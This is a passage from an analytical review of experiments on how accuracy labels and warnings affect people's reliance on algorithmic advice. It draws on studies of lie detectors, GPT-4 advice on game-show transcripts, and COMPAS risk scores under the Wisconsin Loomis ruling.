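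A claim of 60% accuracy raised agreement with predictions about hotel reviews by 12.5 points but made no difference with the faces. In speed dating, too, labels of 60% and 70% hardly differed from no label. This may be because people in the speed-dating experiment answered before they saw each prediction, and people in the face experiment first judged 18 pictures alone, so both groups had opinions of their own to weigh against the advice. People judging reviews had little to go on except the prediction and whatever came with it, so a number, or even random highlighting, could sway them more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the tasks differ in other ways. But the large excess that Lai and Tan found at 50% and 60% seems to depend on people having no view of their own, rather than being a general rule.

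The labels made little difference to joint accuracy. Overstating the 60% aid's accuracy did no visible harm, because that aid was about as accurate as the people using it. With the 90% aid, an accurate label gave the best result in the experiment, 65.2%. That was 2.8 points higher than with the false label of 60%, but about 25 points lower than people would have scored by copying the aid.

### From false labels to honest ones

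False labels are useful because experimenters can change the stated accuracy while keeping everything else the same. With honest labels, comparing a 50% accurate algorithm with an 87% accurate one would normally mean changing the advice too.

But when a low label is false, the advice is better than the label suggests, and people may partly notice this. In the face experiment, agreement was 62.4% when the 60% label was false and 55.7% when it was true. A researcher who ran only the false version would have overestimated how often people follow an aid correctly labelled 60%, although coincidental agreement again accounts for much of the gap. Lai and Tan's 74.5% may be too high for the same reason, since an algorithm that really was right half the time might have made some mistakes that even their participants could see.

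Joint accuracy transfers even less well. When a label understates an algorithm's accuracy, people who rely on it less can make more mistakes even if they understood the label correctly. The same would happen if a label overstated a bad algorithm's accuracy and people relied on it more. The results under true labels are therefore the ones to use for joint accuracy. Lai and Tan do not recommend showing people the false figures; they used them only to learn how people respond to numbers.

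False labels can also occur outside the laboratory. If a system labeled 90% accurate on the basis of test data is only 60% accurate on a customer's cases, its user is in the same position as the people who saw the 60% accurate face detector with a 90% label.

Another approach is to match the advice's actual accuracy to the label. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people a fictional lie detector's verdicts on ten written statements about events such as operations and car accidents. One group read that the detector was 54% accurate and the other that it was 89% accurate, and the researchers set the share of correct verdicts to match. The 373 exclude another 52 people, about one in eight of those still in the sample at that point, who could not pick the stated accuracy out of six options afterwards. The results therefore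 describe people who had taken in the figure, and not every user does.

People stayed closer to the verdicts of the better detector. When it judged a statement to be a lie, they moved its score 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, compared with 22 points for the weaker detector. The label and the advice changed together, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

Loconte and colleagues' study does provide a fair measure of the joint accuracy of people and algorithm when the stated accuracy is true. It used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie; guessing gives 0.5. With the weaker detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector alone 0.54, not a significant difference. With the better one, people scored 0.76 and the detector alone 0.90. People therefore kept about two-thirds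 of the better detector's advantage over guessing, roughly the same share as those who were told the true figure of 87% in Lai and Tan's experiment.

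## Game-show lies: telling people that an adviser is right 20% of the time

Both lie detectors in Loconte and colleagues' experiment did at least slightly better than guessing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, by the economists Haimanti Bhattacharya, Subhasish Dugar and Sanchaita Hazra and the AI researcher Bodhisattwa Majumder, includes an adviser that did much worse. Participants who were correctly told that it was right in only one case in five followed it less than those who did not know. This is the clearest evidence so far that disclosing a low accuracy rate can reduce reliance on bad advice.

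### Three contestants, one of them honest

The cases came from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show of the 1950s. Three contestants all claimed to be the same person, such as an army captain who had climbed to the highest point on five continents. The host read out a signed statement of facts about the real captain, and four judges questioned the contestants and voted. The real captain had to answer truthfully, while the two impostors lied (Hazra and Majumder, *To Tell The Truth*, 2023). All three contestants, including the real captain, shared $250 for every wrong vote.

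The researchers transcribed 195 sessions and kept 132. They dropped those in which most judges had based their votes on a contestant's looks or voice, or had given no clear reason for them. A reader could in principle solve the remaining sessions from the text. In the captain's session, one contestant said Mount Whitney was 20,000 feet high, while the other two gave figures close to the true 14,500.

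The 545 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each read five transcripts and picked which of three contestants they thought was real, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. They could earn a $3 bonus if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was right.

### One model, three advisers

The advice came from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, using a prompt that explained the rules of the show. It picked the real person in 74 of the 132 transcripts (56%). The show's own judges were right about 44% of the time, even though they could see and hear the contestants, according to Hazra's slides for a 2024 talk on *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*.

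All three advisers in the experiment were GPT-4. For the 20% adviser, the researchers randomly drew one transcript that GPT-4 had got right and four that it had got wrong. They used two right and three wrong for the 40% adviser, and three right and two wrong for the 60% adviser.

Each participant had one adviser and answered all five of its transcripts alone before learning that an AI had guessed too. They then saw the two guesses side by side for each transcript and chose which to submit. About half the participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy. The others read how many of the five transcripts it had got right, with the percentage, in the instructions and again beside each guess. Nobody learned which of the AI's guesses were right.

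| Adviser's accuracy | Figure shown? | Switch rate, of all transcripts | First answers right | Final answers right | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 21.5% | 30.1% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 13.6% | 25.5% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 24.3% | 39.8% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 17.1% | 41.8% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 24.9% | 37.4% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 22.9% | 36.2% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

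(The last column uses unrounded figures.)

### Less switching to the weak advisers

When people weren't told how accurate their AI adviser was, they switched to its answer on 22% to 25% of transcripts, whichever adviser they had. They apparently couldn't tell from the guesses that one adviser was three times as accurate as another. When people were told, switching fell to 14% for the adviser that was right 20% of the time and 17% for the one that was right 40% of the time. Both drops were statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for how confident people were in their own guesses and how hard they found each transcript. Being told made no significant difference for the 60% adviser.

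These rates are shares of all transcripts, not of disagreements. The researchers do not give the number of disagreements, but with three options and guesses not much better than chance, a person and the AI should differ on about two-thirds of transcripts. On that estimate, 22% of all transcripts is about 33% of disagreements, and 14% is about 21%.

In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, people without an accuracy figure switched in about 30% of disagreements. Game-show participants were probably about as willing to take advice, although the 22% here makes them look less willing. If the same impostors fooled both GPT-4 and the participants, the two would have agreed more often than assumed in the estimate, and the true switch rates among disagreements would be higher than estimated.

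### How much accuracy did the figure save?

People who did not know that the adviser was right only 20% of the time lost 4.6 percentage points by consulting it, compared with 0.4 points for people who knew. The researchers describe the 0.4-point change as a gain, but their own percentages show a loss. They report that the difference between the two changes is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03) and conclude that disclosure prevented the damage.

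I would put less weight on that conclusion than on the drop in switching.

Both groups finished at about 25%. The informed group lost less because it had started nearly five points lower, before the groups read anything different, and chance could easily explain that gap. The informed group also had fewer right answers to lose. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and they switched at random when they disagreed with it, the uninformed group would lose about 3.3 points and the informed group about 1.1. The informed group would still lose only about 1.8 if it switched as readily as the uninformed group. By this rough calculation, the lower start explains more of the difference than the reduced switching does. The significance test also treats 910 decisions as independent, although only 182 people made them.

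A final accuracy of 25% is better than copying an adviser that is right 20% of the time, but worse than picking a contestant at random. Even people's first answers were below chance on these transcripts, perhaps because the impostors who misled GPT-4 misled people too.

The answer options also limited how much the stated accuracy could help. Participants could only keep their first answer or switch to the AI's, so the label could at most help them avoid a loss. If they had been free to name any contestant, they could have ruled out the AI's choice and guessed between the other two. When an adviser is right 20% of the time, each of those two has on average a 40% chance of being the real one, so guessing between them would have comfortably beaten the participants' own judgement.

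With the 40% adviser, the uninformed group's final accuracy was 37.5%, lower than both its own first answers and the AI alone. The informed group reached 44.0%, which was 2.2 points above its first answers and 4 points above the AI. It was the only one of the six groups to beat both, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

The 60% adviser helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy. Both groups gained about ten points but finished 12 and 14 points below the 60% they would have scored by always copying it, so they got less than half of the possible gain. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI was right in nearly six out of ten disagreements and they were right in fewer than one in four. Switching to the AI's answer every time would have been the best simple rule, but they switched in only about 35% to 38% of disagreements.

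One likely reason is that these participants overrated themselves. On average, they thought their own guesses had a 60% chance of being right, but they were right about 37% of the time. Someone who expects to be right 60% of the time has no particular reason to defer to an adviser with 60% accuracy.

### Why 60% was not news

The researchers explain the results by comparing three quantities: how accurate people think they are, how accurate they expect the AI to be, and how accurate it really is. Without a label, people switch to the AI's answer if they expect the AI to be more accurate than they are. With a label, they replace their expectation with the stated figure. The label therefore changes a decision only if it reverses which of the two the person thinks is more accurate. For example, someone who rates themselves at 50% and expects 60% from the AI will switch when there is no label.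 They will still switch if they are told the AI is 60% accurate, but not if they are told it is 20% accurate.

Participants did expect about 60%. At the end of the session, those who had seen no accuracy figure estimated how many of the AI's five guesses were right, and their average answer was between 2.7 and 2.9 for every adviser.

 For each additional right guess that people credited to the AI, they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to switch on a given transcript.

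These answers came after the switching, so people might have rated the AI highly to justify having relied on it. The researchers therefore asked another 181 people the same question before showing them any advice, and offered $1.50 for a correct answer. The averages were between 3.0 and 3.3, so people held the expectation before they used the adviser. The link between a person's expectation and their switching is still only a correlation.

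*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar link for a different lie detector. Its 2,040 participants each judged whether a stranger's written account of weekend plans was true. Some could buy an algorithm's verdict for five pence, without knowing that it was right 67% of the time. About a third did, and their choice depended partly on how well they thought the algorithm performed compared with people. Another group saw the verdict for free and was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for people with no algorithm. This group, too, gained only about half of what it would have by always copying the algorithm.

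The expectations account also fits the speed-dating results, where only the labels of 90% and 95% clearly increased reliance, though nobody asked those participants what accuracy they had expected. The game-show experiment could not test the effect of a surprisingly high figure, because none of its advisers was better than people expected. It is harder for the account to explain why Lai and Tan's false claim of 50% increased reliance, since that should happen only if people had expected even lower accuracy.

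Asking the 181 extra participants about their expectations beforehand changed how they behaved. With the 20% adviser, the switch rate rose from 22% in the main experiment to 31% when the adviser's accuracy was hidden, and from 14% to 23% when it was disclosed. Disclosure still went with less switching, but it no longer limited the loss of accuracy, which was 6.7 points in the informed group and 4.7 in the uninformed group. The difference between the groups means little, because each had only 30 people and the net losses were ten and seven right answers out of 150. But the informed group's loss was significantly larger than the 0.4 points in the main experiment. Perhaps people who had just estimated that the AI would get three out of five right held on to that estimate after reading that it got one.

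### A figure no developer could give

The label in this experiment described the AI's accuracy on the five transcripts the participant saw. Real labels can't be that specific, because the developer would have to know the answers already, which would make the AI unnecessary.

An honest label based on test data would have shown all three groups GPT-4's overall accuracy, 56%. Some participants would still have seen the five transcripts on which GPT-4 guessed wrong four times. By the researchers' account, the label would have done little to protect them, because 56% would have been close to what they already expected. The experiment is a better guide to tools that are consistently poor at some kind of case and whose developers have measured their accuracy on it.

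Few developers would release a tool that does worse than guessing, so the 40% adviser is a more realistic example of weak advice. Telling people its accuracy reduced switching by about seven points, but the evidence that this improved their own accuracy is weaker. The changes in the two groups differed by 4.5 points (p ≈ 0.09).

Comparisons between advisers also need care, because each adviser came with its own transcripts, and the sets were not equally hard. People's first answers were right 28% of the time on the 20% adviser's transcripts and 41% of the time on the 40% adviser's. Comparing people who were and weren't told the same adviser's accuracy avoids this problem, but each comparison still depends on a single set of five transcripts. With the 20% adviser, switching could correct a wrong answer on only one of the five, so the result depends heavily on how people handled that transcript.

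### Confident accusations

The two detectors in Loconte and colleagues' experiment, labelled 54% and 89% accurate, also showed their confidence in each verdict. Each verdict appeared on a scale from −50 (confidently a lie) to +50 (confidently the truth) and fell into one of five confidence bands. Participants gave their own judgements on the same scale. Loconte and colleagues predicted that people would stay closer to the 89% detector's verdicts when its confidence was higher, and that confidence would make no difference with the 54% detector.

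The gap between people's judgements and the detector's verdicts widened as either detector became more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. For the 89% detector, people's judgements were on average 8 points more trusting than its least confident lie verdicts and 26 points more trusting than its most confident ones. For the 54% detector, the gap grew from 6 points to 40. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations.

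But some of this growth comes from the way they measured it. A person who ignored the detector and left the slider at zero would be about 5 points from its least confident verdicts and about 45 from its most confident. Combining the average gaps with the middle of each confidence band gives a rough idea of where people's judgements ended up:

| Detector's verdict | People's average judgement, 54% detector | People's average judgement, 89% detector |
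|---|---|---|
| Lie, least confident | +1 | +3 |
| Lie, most confident | −6 | −19 |
| Truth, least confident | +11 | +13 |
| Truth, most confident | +22 | +30 |

People moved further towards "lie" when the detector was more confident that a statement was a lie, and further still when the detector had the higher accuracy. They discounted its accusations heavily but did not react against them. They accepted confident verdicts of "truth" more readily, which fits Loconte and colleagues' suggestion that people assume honesty by default and worry about accusing someone falsely. In von Schenk and colleagues' study, people who had no algorithm showed the same reluctance to accuse. They called only 19% of statements lies, although they knew that half were.

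The two experiments agree on overall accuracy where they overlap. In the game-show task, people switched more often when the disclosed accuracy was higher, and in Loconte and colleagues' experiment, people stayed closer to the more accurate detector. However, all of Loconte and colleagues' participants saw an accuracy figure, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure changed anything, or whether 89% was more than people expected.

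Its participants also overrated their own performance. Even those with the 89% detector rated themselves slightly better than it, on average, on a ten-point comparison scale. The more highly people rated themselves, the further their judgments were from the detector's. They received no feedback and no bonus for being right, but the game-show participants, who did have a bonus, also overrated themselves.

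## Bail decisions: the warnings ordered by the Wisconsin Supreme Court

The labels in the experiments so far all stated a number. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a list of written warnings with no accuracy figure. The case was about COMPAS, a computer program that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Wisconsin judges may consider the score at sentencing, but the report that contains it must describe the score's weaknesses. When researchers tested these warnings on members of the public, people's estimates of the risk changed but their decisions about bail did not.

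### The score and the case

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed it to help corrections staff decide where to place offenders and how to treat and supervise them. The program uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to give separate scores, from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violence.

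A score of eight comes from comparing the defendant with a group of people who have similar histories. It does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime. Wisconsin's corrections department tells its staff that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed supervision before will get a medium or high score for violence even without a violent offence on record.

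The scores are only moderately better than guessing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, cites areas under the curve of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS. Guessing would score 0.5. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) reports that COMPAS's yes-or-no predictions are right in slightly more than 65% of cases.

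Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three scales, and the trial judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret.

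The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could at least check the answers that went into the score, and that the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

### What the warnings must say

The court ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS score give the judge five cautions:

1. Northpointe has kept secret how the program weighs its factors and calculates the scores.
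2. The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores class too many minority offenders as high-risk.
4. The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on people in Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
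5. Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing, but for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

The report must also list limits on how judges may use the score. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must explain which other factors support the sentence. The ruling binds all of Wisconsin's trial courts and mid-level appeal courts, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025).

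None of the five cautions gives an error rate. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues write that the court required judges to receive the program's accuracy rate, but the opinion does not support this. The justices had figures available. The state had cited a summary of studies with validity scores between 0.50 and 0.73, and a Californian study had given 0.70 for the general scale. The court said it was in no position to judge the science.

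A single error rate would also have been hard to state, because it depends on the score chosen as the cut-off between "low risk" and "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard that choice as a question of values, since a lower cut-off catches more people who will reoffend but also wrongly labels more harmless people as high risk.

A judge cannot tell from the five cautions how far to discount a score. The third suggests that scores for minority defendants may be too high, but the others give reasons to doubt a score without indicating whether it is too high or too low. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless expected the cautions to help judges give the score its proper weight, and researchers can test whether they do.

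### 878 people and fifty defendants

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) ran that test in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed fifty past cases to 878 Americans who had served on juries but were not recruited as lawyers or judges. The researchers knew from records which defendants had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, gave their confidence, and decided whether to grant bail.

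The experiment had several versions, each of which removed a possible reason for the warnings to fail:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Risk estimates and confidence changed, but bail decisions did not |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information that the predictions have low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with no first decision before the advice | No effect on bail decisions |
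| More cases of violent crime, with scores for general or for violent crime | No change in the results |
| Feedback, and payment for being right | A small effect, only weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | People followed the advice less, especially when it was nearer the truth |

The plain version of the warning made no more difference to ordinary readers' decisions than the court's legalistic wording, which they might not have understood.

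The next version told people that the program's accuracy was low, which the court had left out. This did not change their decisions either, whereas people in the game-show experiment switched less when they read that their adviser was right 20% or 40% of the time. The most likely reason is that COMPAS is more accurate than that, at about two times in three. If people expect a risk score to be right about 60% of the time, as the game-show participants expected of their adviser, learning its actual accuracy gives them little reason to change their minds. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants may have expected something else.

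Participants in the fourth version saw the prediction before making any decision, because people may defend an answer they have already given. The warnings still had no effect on their bail decisions.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača got the same results when they included more violent cases, once with the score for general crime and once with the score for violent crime. Violent cases might have made people more careful, since releasing the wrong person could get somebody hurt.

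Only the combination of feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings reduced reliance at the usual level of significance. The graphical warnings were tested only alongside feedback and payment, so their effect on people who get neither is unknown. The reduction was also harmful, because people ignored more good advice than they would have if they had ignored the same amount of advice at random. If a warning works only in the sense that people follow the program less, a judge has no reason to want it.

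It is unclear why people rejected the better advice, but the warnings may have made them especially wary of extreme predictions. For a defendant who reoffended, a score of nine is more accurate than a score of six, so someone who distrusts very high and very low scores will reject some of the best advice. They would also reject some of the worst, such as a nine for someone who never reoffends, but there would be fewer of those cases if the program is right more often than wrong.

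The researchers found no version in which the warnings helped people identify the defendants who reoffended. Each comparison involved only some of the 878 participants, so the researchers could have missed a small effect on bail decisions. An earlier experiment from the same group suggests that any effect would have been small.

### How much reliance was there to remove?

In that experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told all 103 participants that the program was right for 68% of defendants. Instead of COMPAS, the researchers used a simpler program that they had built from the same Florida data, so that they could measure its accuracy exactly. The participants came from Prolific, which listed them as former jurors, although only 74% confirmed this when asked. They read short descriptions of fifty defendants, with age, sex, charge and criminal record. For each, they predicted whether the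 person would commit a crime within two years, saw the program's prediction, and answered again.

They changed their answer in 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6%. In 340 of these they adopted the program's prediction, and in the other 50 they dropped an answer that the program had just supported. The 340 switches were 23% of the cases in which they had first disagreed with the program, somewhat less than the figure of about 30% for speed-dating participants who saw no accuracy figure.

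The researchers suggest that the modest 68% figure may have discouraged people from relying on the algorithm. They could not test this because every group saw the figure. In the later experiment, information about low accuracy did not change decisions, which counts against the idea.

Participants switched so rarely that a warning could change few final answers by reducing switching. If it had halved the number of switches in this experiment, 170 of the 5,150 final answers would have changed, fewer than two per participant. Among the game-show participants, people who didn't know their adviser's accuracy switched on more than a fifth of all transcripts, so disclosure could change a much larger share of answers.

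Less switching would also have made these people less accurate. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6% after the advice, and copying the program every time would have given them 68%. The researchers' totals imply that the program was right in about 64% of disagreements. Someone who switched the same number of answers at random would have gained about 1.4 percentage points, the same as the participants did, so they were apparently no better than chance at picking out the program's good advice. A warning that discouraged helpful and harmful switches equally would have left them with about 28 fewer right answers for every 100 switches it prevented.

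Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also conclude that people listened to the program more when it predicted no new crime, which would favour defendants. But people had more chances to switch in that direction, because the program predicted no crime for most defendants and people disagreed with it more often there. As a share of disagreements, the pattern reverses. Predictions of a new crime won over a net 80 of 309 dissenting answers (26%), and predictions of no crime won over 210 of 1,149 (18%). (The researchers' table of these counts seems to have its headings swapped. Only the reading used here keeps the program's predictions the same before and after people saw them.)

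The researchers tried two other ways to change how people used the advice, with 20 participants for each variation. Telling people after every case whether the defendant had reoffended did not make them follow the program more or less, even when the first predictions were mostly right or mostly wrong. Paying them 20 pence for each right answer and deducting 20 pence for each wrong one made no difference either. Bonuses for agreeing with the program, however, raised the share of answers people changed by six to eight percentage points, and final accuracy reached 64.5% in the version with the larger penalty for wrongly disagreeing. Groups of 20 are too small to settle much, but the result of paying for right answers fits the speed-dating experiment, where a ten-cent reward for a right answer did not make people follow the algorithm more.

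### When a belief moves and a decision doesn't

Warnings can lower a participant's risk estimate without changing their bail decision, because the estimate can take any value from 0% to 100% while the decision is only whether to grant or refuse bail. Suppose a participant refuses bail whenever they think the chance of a new crime is 50% or higher. If the warnings lower their estimate for a defendant from 75% to 65%, they will still refuse bail.

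A small drop in an estimate changes the decision only if the estimate was just above the threshold. If a participant's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the warnings lower each one by five points, the decision changes only for defendants whose estimates started between 50% and 55%. That is one defendant in twenty, or two or three in a set of fifty.

Even this may overstate the warnings' effect. If a program is less accurate than people thought, its low estimates of risk are as doubtful as its high ones. A sensible reader should then raise the low estimates and lower the high ones, moving both towards the overall rate of reoffending. In the 2019 experiment, 24 of the 50 defendants (48%) reoffended. Someone who moves two-fifths of the way towards that rate will lower an estimate of 75% to 64% and raise an estimate of 20% to 31%. Both estimates stay on the same side of a 50%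 threshold, so neither decision changes.

With a lower threshold, the warning can even make the result harsher. A cautious participant who refuses bail at 30% would have released the second defendant before reading the warning but would jail them afterwards. A warning meant to protect defendants from an unreliable score can therefore harm those with favourable scores.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača's main result was that the warnings changed people's estimates and confidence but not their decisions. This would be expected if most people's estimates stayed on the same side of their thresholds, but the result doesn't prove that they did. People may also have decided on bail partly for other reasons, such as the seriousness of the charge, which the warnings gave them no cause to reconsider.

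The 2019 experiment provides some evidence that people change their threshold for predicting a crime when the penalties for mistakes change. Some participants lost 50 pence for wrongly predicting a crime but only 10 pence for missing one. Before seeing any advice, they predicted a new crime 6.8 percentage points less often than people without these penalties. When the researchers reversed the penalties, people predicted one 10.9 points more often. The Wisconsin warnings concern the quality of the score and include no guidance for judges on how to weigh jailing a harmless person against releasing a dangerous one.

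This also affects how to read other experiments on labels, because the same warning, given to the same people, may appear to work if a researcher asks only for a percentage but fail if the researcher asks only for a yes or no. The decision matters most to a defendant. A changed belief could still matter later, for instance if a judge who was less sure of the risk set a lower bail or reviewed the case sooner, but participants did not have these options.

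### One sentence about race

Another experiment used only the court's third caution. The researchers recruited 225 people through Mechanical Turk and split them into three groups of 75. Each participant read the same forty profiles of defendants from Broward County, Florida, rated each defendant's risk, and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The first group saw only the profiles, the second also saw the COMPAS score, and the third saw the profiles, the score, and a sentence about studies that had questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders. Participants got $1, plus another $2 if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

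| What people saw | Share of predictions right |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and warning | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

The differences between the three groups of people could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15 both for adding the score and for adding the warning). People with the score did no better than people without it, and 14 percentage points worse than they would have done by copying it.

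The sentence was about racial bias, not how often COMPAS is wrong, so this result is not a second failure of accuracy warnings. A reader who heeded it might have discounted high scores for Black defendants and left other scores alone. That could change who is wrongly labelled high-risk without changing overall accuracy. The published results give accuracy for each group as a whole, and do not show whether the warning changed how often people agreed with the score, for Black or for white defendants.

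People may also have skipped the warning. When the researchers asked how they had used the scores, some said they ignored them and others said they started from them or used them as a check, but nobody mentioned the warning. Ninety-nine per cent said the instructions were clear, but this does not show that they read the warning all forty times.

### Scores as anchors

The score did not improve accuracy, so people may have ignored it. To test this, the same researchers ran a second experiment in which one group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, within a range of zero to ten. The profiles were the same.

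People who saw the lowered scores rated defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and people who saw the raised scores rated it at 5.96. Each defendant's lowered and raised scores differed by three to six points, so people's ratings moved by between a third and two-thirds of that difference.

Psychologists call this anchoring. People who see a number start from it and adjust too little, even when they know it is irrelevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list anchoring among the biases that experiments have found in professional judges. In one of those experiments, by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges threw a pair of rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average sentence of five months, compared with eight months for those who rolled a high number.

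A COMPAS score is relevant in a way that dice are not, so some movement towards it is reasonable, and participants could not have known that the scores were false. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong score can shift people's ratings towards it. This fits with the unchanged accuracy in the first experiment, because a score that is right on some cases and wrong on others can move many ratings without making the yes-or-no answers more accurate overall.

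Anchoring is also a reason to doubt that such warnings could do much. A reader who has seen a score of eight may accept that it is unreliable and still start from it. The second experiment did not test whether a warning would weaken this effect, because no group received one. But Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that warnings do change risk estimates, which suggests that readers have some control over anchoring.

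### Would judges respond differently?

Everyone in these experiments was a member of the public. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay people deliberately, because judges differ in their experience with risk scores, the cases they usually hear and local attitudes to jail. With only a few judges, these differences could obscure the effect of the advice. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) adds that crowd workers only make predictions, whereas experts make decisions, but argues that it and similar studies can still reveal general patterns in how people use risk assessments.

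Judges might respond more to the warnings than lay people do, because they can ask lawyers about a score and, under the Loomis ruling, must give reasons for a sentence that don't depend on the score. They might also respond less, because they will see the same five cautions in report after report. The experiments lasted only one sitting, so they can't show how people respond after seeing the warnings many times.

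The best evidence from a real court comes from a randomised trial of a different score, and the trial did not test warnings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed this trial, which took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history and led to a recommendation of either cash bail or release without payment. The judge received the assessment in 948 randomly chosen cases and did not receive it in the other 943.

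Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and seeing the recommendation added about 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2.0). Agreement rose by the same amount among the lay participants in the 2019 experiment, from 71.7% to 77.3%, though the tasks and scores were different. On this measure, at least, lay people seem a reasonable guide to how far a judge will follow a score.

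The lay experiments are a worse guide to whether a judge should follow an algorithm's recommendation. In those experiments the program was more accurate than the people, so a warning that made them ignore it would have lowered their accuracy. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation did not change how often the judge misclassified defendants, so a warning that made the judge ignore it would not have increased those errors. Following it every time would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

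Judges can respond to a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright (2024) compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright's explanation is that judges can point to the algorithm if someone they release then commits a violent crime. If so, telling judges that the algorithm errs may not change much, since a recommendation can protect them from blame whether or not it is accurate. But a warning in the file might weaken that protection by making it harder to say that nobody could have known. No experiment here has tested that.

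Studies also suggest that judges do not usually rely too much on risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override the scores, and that in Virginia the scores' influence on sentences shrank over time. Whether the overrides are good depends on the judge. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which the review describes, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address outside the state, which does not predict misconduct well. A general warning would encourage both groups to trust their own judgement, even though the second group would do better by following the algorithm.

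The experiments also asked about bail, whereas the Loomis warnings apply to sentencing. A bail decision depends largely on what the defendant might do next, which is what the score is meant to predict. A sentence also has to punish and deter, and the court barred judges from using the score to set its length. The score should therefore influence a sentence less to begin with, leaving less influence for a warning to remove. One of the five cautions, that COMPAS was not made for sentencing, is irrelevant at a bail hearing, and COMPAS does have a scale for risk before trial, so participants who disregarded that caution may have been right to do so.

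*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court should not have relied on warnings and judges' discretion at all. If COMPAS was too unreliable to use without a judge's oversight, the court needed evidence that oversight would fix the problem, and there was very little. The experiments support this objection to the warnings. They are less informative about the ruling's other requirement, that judges justify a sentence on independent grounds, because no participant had to write down reasons. Loomis's case shows how a judge might easily meet that requirement, by stating afterwards that the score had made no difference.

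## Loans and investments: do people misread the percentage or overrate themselves?

People who are told an algorithm's true accuracy often rely on it less than that figure justifies. They might misread the percentage, for instance by treating 75% as little better than even odds, or they might understand it but believe they can do better themselves. A clearer label could correct the misreading, but people who overrate their own skill would need to learn their own accuracy as well as the algorithm's.

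Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest showing an AI's accuracy on held-out data if people misjudge that accuracy. They suggest better incentives, or designs that make people stop and think, if people judge it correctly but still prefer their own worse answers.

### Weighing 20% and 80%

People who choose between gambles tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this with a formula, the probability weighting function:

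W(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, W(p) is the weight a person gives it in a decision, and g sets how much W(p) differs from p. When g is 1, the two are equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.61 for gambles with cash prizes.

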